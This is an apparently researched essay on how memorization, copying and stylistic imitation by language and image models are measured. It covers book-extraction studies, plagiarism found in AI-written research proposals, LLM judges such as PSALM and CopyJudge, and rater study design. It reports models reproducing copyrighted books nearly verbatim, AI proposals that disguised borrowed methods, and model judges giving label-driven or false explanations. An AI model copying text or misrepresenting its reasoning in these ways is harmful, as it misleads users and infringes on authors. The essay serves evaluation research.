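The ferry sentence becomes a single block of 25 matching words in the second step, but the third step drops it for being too short. Four consecutive sentences copied this closely would just reach the 100-word minimum. Ahmed and colleagues accept that they will miss some real copying because they want every match they keep to be strong evidence of memorization. A reader who is asked whether the ferry sentence is a copy has no reason to be so strict.

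### How much do models reproduce?

Researchers can measure memorization without raters if they have the books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each step, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, since $0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$.

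Most models had memorized very little of most books, with some extreme exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. By the same standard, it had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist*, and less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. Given the first few words, the model reproduced almost the entire *Harry Potter* book.

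Cooper and colleagues also ran their test on works the models could not have trained on, such as books published after Llama's training. Only copyright notices and famous quotations passed the threshold. These were probably not false positives, because the models had likely memorized them from the many other places they appear. But a reader judging whether an output copied a particular novel would be right to ignore such passages.

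Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books. Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover the text of thirteen books from four chatbots released in 2025. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered at most 10% of the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a much higher estimate, which has led to a dispute about what counts as a match. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and counted every word of the book that fell within a matching run of five or more words in any output, excluding matches that also appeared in the prompt. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

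In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measure is invalid. He also co-wrote the two other book studies, so he is defending a rival method. Five words such as "two cups on the table" could come from anyone. The summary also gives the model the names, the events and their order, so it can rebuild short runs without having memorized them. He also objects that Liu and colleagues didn't test books published after the models' training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, the model still "reproduced" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

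One version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports that when they fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Matches covered 48.5% of the text on average, so runs of 50 or more words covered only about 2.7%. But such runs covered 69% of *Coraline* for GPT-4o, which neither coincidence nor hints in a summary could explain. Cooper's objections therefore undermine most of the average coverage but not the evidence that some books are heavily memorized. Liu and colleagues' controls, which compared books with outputs about unrelated books, can rule out coincidence but not hints from a summary of the right book.

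Two other papers also require comparison with text the model has not seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses such controls in tests on Wikipedia entries, public domain books and emails. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) also responds to researchers who argue that models can complete passages they never trained on, and who therefore doubt that reproduced text is evidence of memorization. The passages those researchers treated as unseen included quotations from the US Constitution, which models have surely seen elsewhere.

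Even if Liu and colleagues' coverage figures are too high, their finding that coverage rose with a book's popularity matters for human raters. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70. Readers also recognise popular books more often, so a panel could seem to detect memorization fairly well when it was only recognising bestsellers, and it would miss the obscure books that a model had memorized.

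Models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one in the prompt. Among matching runs longer than 20 words, 40% of GPT-4o's, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's came from elsewhere in the book. Many rating studies show the original excerpt beside the imitation, but even a careful rater with only that excerpt would miss text copied from another chapter.

### Copied plots and characters

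Matching words doesn't detect a story that takes its plot from a novel but rewrites every sentence. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of copying as well as literal copying. To test literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared its continuation with the novel's next 50 words, using the ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.8. To test copying of plot and characters, they gave it the opening of a story based on one of 118 novels and asked for an original story. A program then checked how many of about 20 key events from the novel, and how many of its characters' names, appeared in the result. The cut-offs were five events and three names.

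Literal copying rose from 0.2% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 10.5% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Character copying rose from 4.5% to 15.6%, and event copying rose from 2.3% to either 5.9% or 6.9% (the paper gives both figures). GPT-4 copied less text literally than GPT-3.5 but borrowed more events and characters, so a researcher who counted only matching words would have concluded that GPT-4 was more original.

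Some of the overlap may come from the prompt, because a story that starts in the novel's world will naturally continue there. Chen and colleagues left out characters named in the prompt, but events that follow from the opening are harder to separate out.

They also checked the program against people, who read the stories with a list of the novel's events and characters and marked the ones they found. The F1 score for agreement, which is 1 when the program and the people mark exactly the same items, was 0.96 for characters and 0.76 for events. Names are easy to match, but deciding whether a boy who receives a strange invitation is living through the same event as Harry Potter getting his letter takes judgment. The annotators' task was also easier than identifying the source unaided, because the list told them which book to compare the story with and what to look for.

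### What do experts find when they look for a source?

Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 natural language processing researchers and gave them AI-written research documents on topics they knew well. They told the researchers to assume plagiarism and search for the original. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that earlier papers had presented as successes. The researchers scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy, with each part of the method matching a part of an earlier one).

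The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the alleged sources' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all 50 documents). Some of the other authors couldn't be reached, so their cases weren't checked. With only 50 documents, the 95% interval for the confirmed share runs from about 14% to 37%.

The system that wrote the new proposals had its own plagiarism filter, which missed these cases and removed only about 1% of all the proposals. OpenScholar found the true source for one of the confirmed cases, and Turnitin found none. These tools date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably search better.

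Experts had reached a very different conclusion when they were asked about novelty. Si and colleagues, who built the system that Gupta and Pruthi used, had experts rate AI-written and human-written proposals without suggesting that any were copied. Those experts rated the AI's proposals as more novel. Si and colleagues published four of the AI proposals. Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave one of them a 5 and another a 4, and each source's authors confirmed the score. The proposal that got a 5 renamed the original paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" but otherwise used the same method. The earlier experts had not identified the source.

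The most likely explanation is that reviewers asked about novelty compare a proposal with what they remember, while reviewers asked to find a source search for one. If so, a high novelty rating means only that the reviewer didn't recall anything similar. But the two studies shared only four documents and used different reviewers, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

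People who assume plagiarism can also see too much of it, just as hearing that an image was a copy raised similarity ratings. In four cases, researchers whose work had allegedly been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more. Their confirmations are a useful check, but researchers may be quick to see their own ideas in someone else's proposal. Gupta and Pruthi also included no human-written proposals. Human researchers borrow from earlier work too, and equally suspicious experts might have given some of their proposals a 4 or 5. The individual cases are therefore more convincing than the 24% rate, especially since anyone can compare the documents with their sources.

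### Does copied text seem unoriginal?

Readers who can't search for a passage's source might still notice that it feels second-hand. If so, their judgments of novelty should match a program's measure of how unusual the wording is. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim et al., 2025) tested this with 26 professional writers, who made 8,618 judgments of short expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI passages, mostly by open models whose training data is public. The writers marked whether each expression made sense alone, made sense in context and was novel, and an expression that met all three conditions counted as creative. The study also measured each expression's n-gram novelty, or how improbable it was given the word sequences in trillions of tokens of training text.

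Writers' judgments of creativity were related to n-gram novelty, but the two often disagreed. The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative nearly doubled (an odds ratio of 1.96) with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. But writers judged expressions in the most n-gram-novel quarter "not creative" about 91% of the time. Some of those expressions were odd, such as GPT-5's image of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the expressions judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of ordinary word sequences.

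The writers also disagreed about which expressions were creative. Three of them judged most expressions. Among the most n-gram-novel expressions, the share that no writer called creative was 79%. It would have been 91% if the writers had always agreed and about 75% ($0.91^3$) if they had judged independently, so their judgments were much closer to independence than to full agreement. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, but this version of kappa assumes 50% chance agreement. It corresponds to 89% raw agreement, most of which comes from writers agreeing that ordinary expressions were not novel.

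Saakyan and colleagues did not test whether writers can detect copying, and they chose human passages that were not in the models' training data. But their results suggest that writers' sense of novelty would be a poor way to detect copying. The writers responded to how well a phrase worked in its context, which doesn't depend on whether someone else wrote it first. A striking sentence that a model copied from an obscure book would probably seem novel to them.

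### Copied images

People recognise a copied picture faster than a copied paragraph, but they still need to have seen the original. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) trained image generators on sets of celebrity faces. The generators trained on 300 or 3,000 faces produced full copies of some of them, while the one trained on 30,000 did not. A researcher can easily find the original in a set of 300 or 3,000 faces.

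Commercial image generators learn from far more pictures than a panel of raters could search. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) took 100,000 prompts from real users, generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used a program to compare each one with about 400 million training images. That was only about 40% of the training data, so an image without a match might still be a copy of something in the other 60%. Some matches also scored high only because both images had a simple texture, which unrelated images can share.

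Human ratings are more useful once a program has found a candidate match. The copy-detection project ICDiff had people score how much generated images replicated existing ones, from 0 to 5, and trained a program to predict those scores. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compared the program's scores with a measure of how much of one image's local detail reappears in the other. Among pairs the program gave the top score of 5, the share of reused detail ranged from 4% to 93%.

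Part of that spread may be the program's error, since the scores were its predictions and not actual ratings. The researchers also devised the measure of reuse themselves and validated it on images made by pasting patches of one picture into another, which is the kind of copying it detects best. But the spread would also be wide if people rate the overall likeness of two pictures. A generator that redrew a famous photograph from scratch, with the same pose and lighting, could get a 5 for replication and almost nothing for reuse.

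## Can a language model replace the human panel?

Once someone has found a possible source for an output, a person or a program still has to decide how close the two are. Human panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language-model judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of human raters.

The simplest model judge is a single prompt. In *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo rated how well models' continuations of five novels matched the novelists' styles on a scale of 1 to 5. To exclude broken outputs, the researchers gave it only the continuation with the highest BLEU score for each novel, model and setting. That filter favours continuations that repeat the novelist's words, so some high style scores may reflect copying.

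### How PSALM scores a pair of texts

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, split the question into smaller ones. Their judge, PSALM, makes ten separate comparisons of a source text and a second text, based on EU copyright law. For writing style, it works like this:

1. The model gets both texts and six instructions, which cover vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, paragraph organisation and tone. For vocabulary, it has to compare variety, word length and formality while ignoring the meaning.
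2. For each instruction, it picks one of five levels, from "clearly different or opposite" to "identical or near-identical".
3. A final instruction lists the six results with a weight for each, such as 20–25% for vocabulary and about 5% for tone. The model picks one overall level and explains its choice.
4. The program converts that level into a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

The weights appear only as text in the prompt and no program calculates with them, so it's unclear how closely the model follows them. Scharrenberg and Sun chose them by judgment, drawing on case law and literary theory.

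| Comparison | Most weight | Least weight |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary, sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters | Addresses to the reader |
| Character | Distinctive traits, development, relationships | Generic role, such as mentor |
| Plot structure | Order and causes of events, overall architecture | General plot functions |
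| Scene sequence | Content and internal structure of scenes | Standard scene types |
| World-building | Geography, rules such as a magic system | General logic of the world |
| Parody | Reminding readers of the source, while differing from it | Fair balance between the parties' rights |
| Pastiche | Recognisable imitation of style, artistic skill | Transformation, proportionality |
| Quotation | Actual quoted passages, a legitimate purpose | Fair balance, prior publication of the source |
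| Stock elements | Genre conventions, stock characters | Themes, technical necessities |

High scores on the first six comparisons point towards infringement, while high scores on the last four point towards a legal exception or a likeness that any work in the genre would have.

This design scores style and content separately, which avoids the worst problem with a bare 1-to-7 scale. The Hemingway-like story about the lighthouse inspector should score high on writing style and low on plot. However, Scharrenberg and Sun count writing style towards infringement because they read EU law as protecting an author's creative choices, including stylistic ones, and an American lawyer would have to leave that score out.

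### What PSALM's validation measured

To test PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun made 50 pairs of texts, one for each of the five levels in ten comparisons. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every pair five times. Of the 250 scores, 211 (84%) were within 0.1 of the expected value and 237 (95%) were within 0.2. The levels are at least 0.2 apart, so a score within 0.1 matches the intended level exactly.

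Twelve of the 13 larger errors were scores that were too low for pairs that should have scored 0.8. PSALM underrated close but not identical texts in 12 of 50 runs, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding infringement. The scores for character and pastiche varied the most, averaging 0.64 at this level. That average and the reported spread fit three runs at 0.8, one at 0.5 and one at 0.3, even though all five runs compared the same two texts with the model's randomness setting at zero.

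The test mainly shows that PSALM applies its own checklist consistently. To make a "moderately similar" pair, the researchers kept half of the checklist's features and changed the other half. Reviewers then revised any ambiguous pair until they agreed on it, which removed the kind of case that people go to court over. Because the same checklist determined the right answers, it could omit something judges care about and still pass. No copyright lawyer or literary expert labelled the pairs, and Scharrenberg and Sun say the results show stable measurement, not legal validity.

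Scharrenberg and Sun then used PSALM on a small Llama model fine-tuned on translated Dutch literature from before 1900. Its writing-style scores rose to nearly 1, but at least 90% of its outputs were exact copies of the source passages, which a simple text match would have caught. They then tried unlearning, a further round of training meant to remove some of the books. Exact copies of those books disappeared, but scores for writing style and narrative voice still averaged about 0.25–0.35, compared with 0.18 for the original model in English and 0.08 in Dutch. They take this as a sign that models retain style separately from wording. But BLEU and ROUGE scores also stayed above the original model's level, so PSALM may have been responding to leftover wording.

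### Recognising a new style

*From Imitation to Innovation* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with a purpose-built measure of style. Each had to decide whether an AI-made image deserved its own copyright for its distinct style, or didn't because it was generic or infringed an artist's work. Artists and legal experts supplied the reference answers. The general models first judged the images alone, then with the results of a program that groups images by style.

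| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with style groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 86% |
| Qwen2-VL | 34% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 34% | 74% |
| CSD, a style-similarity model | 77% | – |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the general models must have leaned consistently towards the wrong answer. The dataset has 542 images with their own copyright and at least 1,278 without, so always answering "no copyright" would be right at least 70% of the time. CSD's 77% is less impressive against that baseline. Jia and colleagues had also fine-tuned CSD on their own collection of art, while the general models had only a prompt.

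Nobody can tell whether a style is new without knowing the existing ones. The general models improved greatly once they had information from the researchers' collection of 364,297 works by 2,785 artists. They probably failed without it for the same reason that raters miss text copied from a book they haven't read.

All three general models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on this dataset. More recent work on image style tests how well a picture matches a named style such as watercolour, which is a different task.

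### Do the judges agree with people?

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses copies of GPT-4o to decide whether one image copied another. The model lists the elements of both images and removes those that copyright doesn't protect. Three copies then score the similarity of what remains, see each other's scores and reasons, and revise their own for up to five rounds. Another copy gives the final score. *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows a judge two good examples of a style before each picture it scores. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) tests models as judges of speaking style in role-played dialogue.

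| Task | Judge | Judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying between images | GPT-4o copies in debate | 75.7% correct | No figure |
| Match to an art style | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | r = 0.33 | r = 0.25 |
| Speaking style | GPT-4o and Gemini | r above 0.30 | r = 0.25 |

CopyJudge's 75.7% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 73% that a program would get by never flagging anything. Liu, Shi and colleagues tested it on 4,000 image pairs that people had scored from 0 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as infringement. The 73% is inferred from methods that flagged nearly every pair and were right about 27% of the time. A detector trained on 36,000 similar pairs reached 79.9%. CopyJudge did much better on famous cartoon characters (92%) and artworks (93%), but the researchers had picked those 120 images by hand as clear examples.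 In one of its failures, CopyJudge gave a 2 to two pictures of the same person in different poses and clothes, which people had given a 5.

In the other two studies, the judges agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. That sounds like a good reason to replace the panel, but it only means that a judge matches a single rater. If any two raters correlate at 0.253, as they did for speaking style, the average of $n$ raters should correlate with one more rater at

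$$\frac{0.253\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.253(n-1)}}$$

This gives 0.32 for two raters and 0.48 for 25. A judge that correlates at just over 0.30 is therefore worth about two people.

The figures for art style are less reliable. The human figure of 0.25 comes from a separate set of 50 images, and its 95% interval includes zero. In the main test, three members of the project team without art training rated the pictures, with only one rater per picture. A much simpler measure, how much the picture differed from the original photograph, correlated with their ratings at 0.41, a higher correlation than the judge's. Most of the test pictures came from sequences that gradually turn a photograph into a painting, so the amount of change helped predict the ratings.

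Lokesh and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to imitate the large one. It nearly matched the large model's agreement with people (0.29), but its average scores ranged from 2.7 for Pop Art to 7.8 for watercolour, while the human averages stayed between 4.8 and 6.4. A researcher who used it to compare imitations of different styles would mostly be measuring the smaller model's bias for or against each style.

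Programs may agree with people more on plot and character than on style. Scharrenberg and Sun cite AIStorySimilarity, an earlier system for comparing stories, whose scores correlated with human annotations at 0.72 to 0.85. Results for literary quality vary with what the judge scores. *CLIN* (2026) tested seven models on short Persian literary texts, and none matched human raters well on attractiveness or emotion.

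A formal test can check whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. To pass, the model must agree with the rest of the group about as well as each annotator does, with some allowance in the model's favour. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper about the inner workings of language models, uses the test on two tasks with three annotators and 50 items each. Both model judges passed, one against all three annotators and the other against two. But neither task involved imitation, and passing shows only that a model could replace one member of a panel.

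### The judges' own biases

Earlier research reviewed by Haverals and Martin found that language-model judges can favour a passage because of its position, its length or the model family that wrote it. Position is the easiest of these to control. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), for example, randomizes the order in which GPT-4o is given two passages. Length is harder to control because it can be part of a style. A judge that favours longer passages would mark down a good imitation of a terse writer.

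Author labels affect models' choices much more than people's. In the 2026 version of their study, now titled *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin report that 13 models chose GPT-4's passages over Queneau's 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between the correct-label and swapped-label rates was 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. The effect went in the same direction for all 13 models.

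The models' explanations changed with the labels too. For the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones. With correct labels, they praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's translation. When the same text had an AI label, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible". GPT-4o Mini praised the lipogram for leaving out "e", though the letter appears in it nine times. A convincing explanation doesn't make a score right, although supporters of judges like PSALM and CopyJudge often cite the written reasons as an advantage over a bare score.

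Evidence is mixed on whether model judges prefer model-written text. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to score model-written texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's creativity ratings closely matched those of the human annotators. Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge passages by all 14, and without labels the models chose the AI's passage over Queneau's 54.5% of the time. This preference is about as strong as human readers' preference for GPT-4's passages (55.3%) and much smaller than the effect of a label.

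### Many runs of one judge

These judges have strong practical advantages over a human panel. StyleJudge's small model takes about 39 seconds per picture on one modest graphics chip. At that speed, it could make as many judgments as Chakrabarty's 544 readers and experts in about five days. CopyJudge takes 89 seconds per pair because of the debate, but it can judge many pairs at once. A model can also compare an output with far more possible sources than any panel could read. Each run can start with no memory of the previous pair, which may influence a person's next score.

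Repeatability is a weaker reason to replace the panel with a model than it seems. In Haverals and Martin's tests, the models' average consistency across three runs was 0.78, where 1 would mean the same answer every time. A perfectly consistent model would still repeat its mistakes. If a model is right on 66% of pairs and gives the same answers in all 25 runs, the majority vote of those runs is also right on 66% of pairs. A majority vote of 25 equally accurate people with independent errors would be right far more often.

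Using several models helps only if their errors differ. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) checked four models against each other because expert judges of literary translation are scarce and expensive. The models' rankings agreed moderately well, with Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) between 0.36 and 0.62. But any mistake all four shared, such as overrating smooth, conventional prose, would also raise that agreement.

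Combining a judge with other kinds of measure is more promising. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges, embeddings and overlap scores tell authors and styles apart, and found that combinations of different measures consistently beat any single one. But an average of several measures is hard to interpret if they measure different things. *PersonalBench* (2026) scored 1,000 imitations of 50 authors with a language-model judge, LUAR and classical stylometry, and the main scores were almost uncorrelated (absolute correlations below 0.07). At most one of the three can be a good measure of what readers mean by style, unless they mean several unrelated things.

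A judge is also easy to exploit once someone uses its score as a target. Liu, Shi and colleagues used CopyJudge to rewrite the prompts behind 200 memorized images until its infringement score fell, then measured the result with the same score. The average fell from 0.87 to 0.47, while an older method that didn't use the judge reached 0.61. They report no human ratings of the new images, so human raters might see less improvement than the scores suggest.

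## How should an evaluation of imitation be designed?

Suppose a publishers' association wants to know whether a new language model copies or imitates 20 living novelists. A better study than the simplest one would start by splitting that question into parts. The simplest study would show people a passage by the model beside a page by the novelist and ask how similar they are. It would produce a number quickly, but it would be unclear what that number measured.

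### One question for each construct

The association is really asking whether the model repeats the novelists' sentences, whether it takes their characters and plots, and whether its prose reads like theirs. A passage can do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own materials and wording.

| Construct | Materials | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | The passage and all the novelist's books | How many words fall in long runs that also appear in a book? |
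| Copied plot or characters | The passage and the most similar scene in the books | Which particular events and characters appear in both? Ignore the style and anything common in the genre. |
| Stylistic closeness | Several excerpts by the novelist and two new passages | Which passage is closer to this novelist's sentences, word choice and narrative voice? Ignore what happens in it. |

Each question tells raters what to compare and what to ignore, so that the choice isn't left to them.

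Tests of style and of plot borrowing also need different prompts. To test style, the researcher writes five short scene outlines per novelist and gives them to the model and to human imitators. The outlines should not resemble the novelist's own plots, or raters could choose by subject rather than style, a problem that Gupta and Ishihara avoided by changing the product category. Because the outlines supply the plot, the researcher can't use these passages to test whether the model borrows plots. The model therefore also writes five stories per novelist without an outline, which brings the total to 200 passages.

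Some recent studies already measure style separately from other qualities. *AuthorMix* (2026), a study of rewriting text in another author's style, asked raters about meaning, fluency and style separately, so a rater who found a passage clumsy could record that under fluency instead of style. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) reports a style score from six authorship classifiers alongside measures of how much text the output shares with the author's corpus. A model that raised its style score by copying sentences would score high on both style and overlap.

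### Search before anyone compares

Before raters see the passages, a program should compare all 200 passages with every book by all 20 novelists, not only the excerpts shown to raters, because a passage in one novelist's style can contain another's sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their fine-tuned outputs for copying and report low overlap (ROUGE-L between 0.16 and 0.23) with excerpts by the authors being imitated.

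To find borrowed plots, the researcher can list the main events and characters of each book, then have a person or a language model propose the scene closest to each passage. Raters then judge the passage alongside that scene.

Because the search returns the most similar scene out of thousands, even an independently written story will get a fairly good match. To measure this effect, the researcher runs the same search on human-written stories from the same prompts and mixes those matches with the model's, without labels. If raters find three shared events in the typical match for a human story and four in the typical match for a model story, there is little evidence of copying.

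Researchers should keep passages with copied sentences in the style test but report the results with and without them. With only the combined result, a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which reused its sample reviews, would get credit for imitating the style when it had copied text.

### What the raters see

Because authorship labels affect ratings, the form should not show who wrote each passage. Researchers should also remove other clues to authorship by putting all the passages in the same font, making the apostrophes match and trimming the passages to similar lengths. The order of the pairs, and which passage appears on the left, should vary at random for each rater, as in Chakrabarty's study.

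Hiding the author's name removes some prejudice but makes the task harder. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), people rated anonymised fragments of novels for how literary they were. The gap between the most and least literary novels remained, but some differences related to genre and the author's gender disappeared. Participants found short fragments hard to rate, and sometimes agreed that a phrase stood out but disagreed on whether it was literary.

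More reference material should help raters. *HyperStyler* showed them eight texts by the target author before asking which of two new texts the author was more likely to have written. For a novelist, the variety of the texts matters more than the number, since raters who read eight excerpts from one book would mostly learn about that book.

Living authors can supply unpublished pages to use in the test as the novelist's own writing. The model can't have memorized those pages, and readers can't recognise them. A novel published after the model's training data was collected would also work, though raters would have to say whether they had read it.

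### What does a 5 out of 7 mean?

Suppose raters score the model's passages for similarity to the novelists' pages, and the average is 5 out of 7. The table shows two invented studies with that result.

| Passage compared with the novelist's page | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| By another novelist in the same genre | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| By a human imitator | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| By the new model | 5.0 | 5.0 |
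| By the same novelist, from a different book | 5.5 | 6.2 |

In Study A, raters judge the model's text to be nearly as close to the novelist's style as her own writing is, and closer than the human imitators' text. In Study B, they judge it to be only slightly closer than the text of a novelist who wasn't imitating anyone. A score of 5 for the model is compatible with both results, so the other three rows are needed to tell them apart.

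One way to express this is to calculate how far the model gets from the unrelated baseline to the same-author baseline:

$$\text{position} = \frac{M - U}{S - U}$$

Here $M$ is the model's average, $U$ the average for unrelated novelists and $S$ the average for two passages by the same novelist. The model's position is $3.0/3.5 = 86\%$ in Study A and $0.4/1.6 = 25\%$ in Study B. The human imitators' positions are 57% and 31%. The calculation treats every step on the scale as equal, and when $U$ and $S$ are close together, a small error in either can change the result a lot. If $U$ in Study B were 4.3 or 4.9 instead of 4.6, the model's position would be 37% or 8%.

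The choice of each baseline affects the result. An unrelated passage from a different genre would make $U$ too low and the model's imitation look better than it is. Two passages from the same book share characters and setting, which would make $S$ too high. Some authors are also more consistent than others. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent reviewers in their collection, whose own reviews were 0.13 apart on average, compared with 0.20 for a typical person. Human imitators vary in skill and effort, so the study should describe who they were, how long they had and how much they were paid.

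Overlap counts need baselines too. Gupta and Ishihara compared sentences by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the number found in either, then averaged each author's highest score. Two halves of a reviewer's own texts scored 0.33, so a score that might look like copying can reflect how much people repeat themselves. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 to 0.92 against the reviews it was imitating, and GPT 5.2 scored about 0.15.

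Each batch should contain every kind of pair, in random order, because raters use a scale differently depending on what else they see.

### Scales or choices?

Raters could also choose between passages instead of scoring them. Rating scales are common in research on generated text. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), 82 of 147 studies in one survey used them, although critics say they are unintuitive and produce low agreement among raters.

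*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Some workers rated how positive each term was on a 9-point scale. Others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, which settles five of the six possible comparisons among the four. Kiritchenko and Mohammad split each method's answers into random halves and correlated the resulting scores. With all the data, the correlation was 0.98 for the best-worst choices and 0.95 for the scale, and the choices needed only 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The gap was much wider for difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for the choices and 0.17 for the scale.

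Passages of 400 words are much harder to compare than short phrases. Four of them plus the reference excerpts would be a lot for the novelists to keep in mind, so asking them to choose between two is more realistic.

Choices don't always work better. For Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, 60 people judged summaries of news articles, and another 60 judged the same summaries on a different quality. Half the judgments in each case came from a 7-point scale and half from ranking the five summaries of an article. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles ordered scales:

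| Quality judged | 7-point scale | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Most of the summaries contained hardly any repetition, so people who had to rank them were probably choosing almost arbitrarily.

Copying, like repetition, is likely to be absent from most outputs. A rater who must say which of two independent stories copies more will have to guess. Derivativeness is therefore better rated on a scale with a description at every point, from "nothing in common beyond the genre" to "the same events in the same order with the same characters". A forced choice makes sense for stylistic closeness because every passage has some style.

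Choices give only relative judgments. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how people judge computer-generated gestures, makes this point and recommends labelling the points of a scale and showing raters poor and excellent examples first. These examples deliberately give every rater the same anchors. Evaluations that use choices can address the problem by including the novelist's own pages among the options. A model could beat human imitators 90% of the time and still be far from the novelist's style. If readers chose its passage over her real page half the time, they couldn't tell which was closer to her style.

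Model judges also seem to do better when they compare pairs of texts. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5 ranked documents by writing style, and its ranking correlated with a human ranking at 0.79 when it compared pairs and at 0.61 when it scored each document from 1 to 10. That test used only ten documents.

### How many raters?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable the average of several raters is than one rater. If $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation expected between two raters' scores, then the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

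$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The formula follows from splitting the variation in scores into a share $\rho$ that comes from real differences between passages and a share $1-\rho$ that comes from everything else. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the rest by $k$. Solving for the number of raters gives

$$k = \frac{\rho_k(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho_k)}$$

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a panel needs $4(1-\rho)/\rho$ raters, where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rater. Kappa can serve as a rough substitute for $\rho$. Chakrabarty's general readers had a kappa of 0.10 for style in prompted text, so a panel of them would need $4 \times 0.90/0.10 = 36$ raters. The experts' kappa was 0.58, so their panel would need $4 \times 0.42/0.58 = 2.9$, or three.

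| Readers and text | Kappa | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers, prompted | 0.10 | 36 | 81 |
| General readers, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 12 | 26 |
| Experts, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 4 | 8 |
| Experts, prompted | 0.58 | 3 | 7 |

By this measure, three experts per pair were about enough for the prompted passages (0.81), while 19 general readers fell short (0.68).

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a similarity task. In each of two rounds, they collected 13 ratings of how similar in meaning the words were in each of 353 pairs. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed at 0.574, and averages of 13 agreed at 0.940, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.946. They also explain that kappa can stand in for $\rho$ if it penalises disagreements by the square of their size, because that version is equivalent to the reliability used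 in the formula. With only two options, ordinary kappa is the same as that version.

However, they know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. The researcher should therefore report the share of readers who chose the model's passage, which is an average, as well as which passage won.

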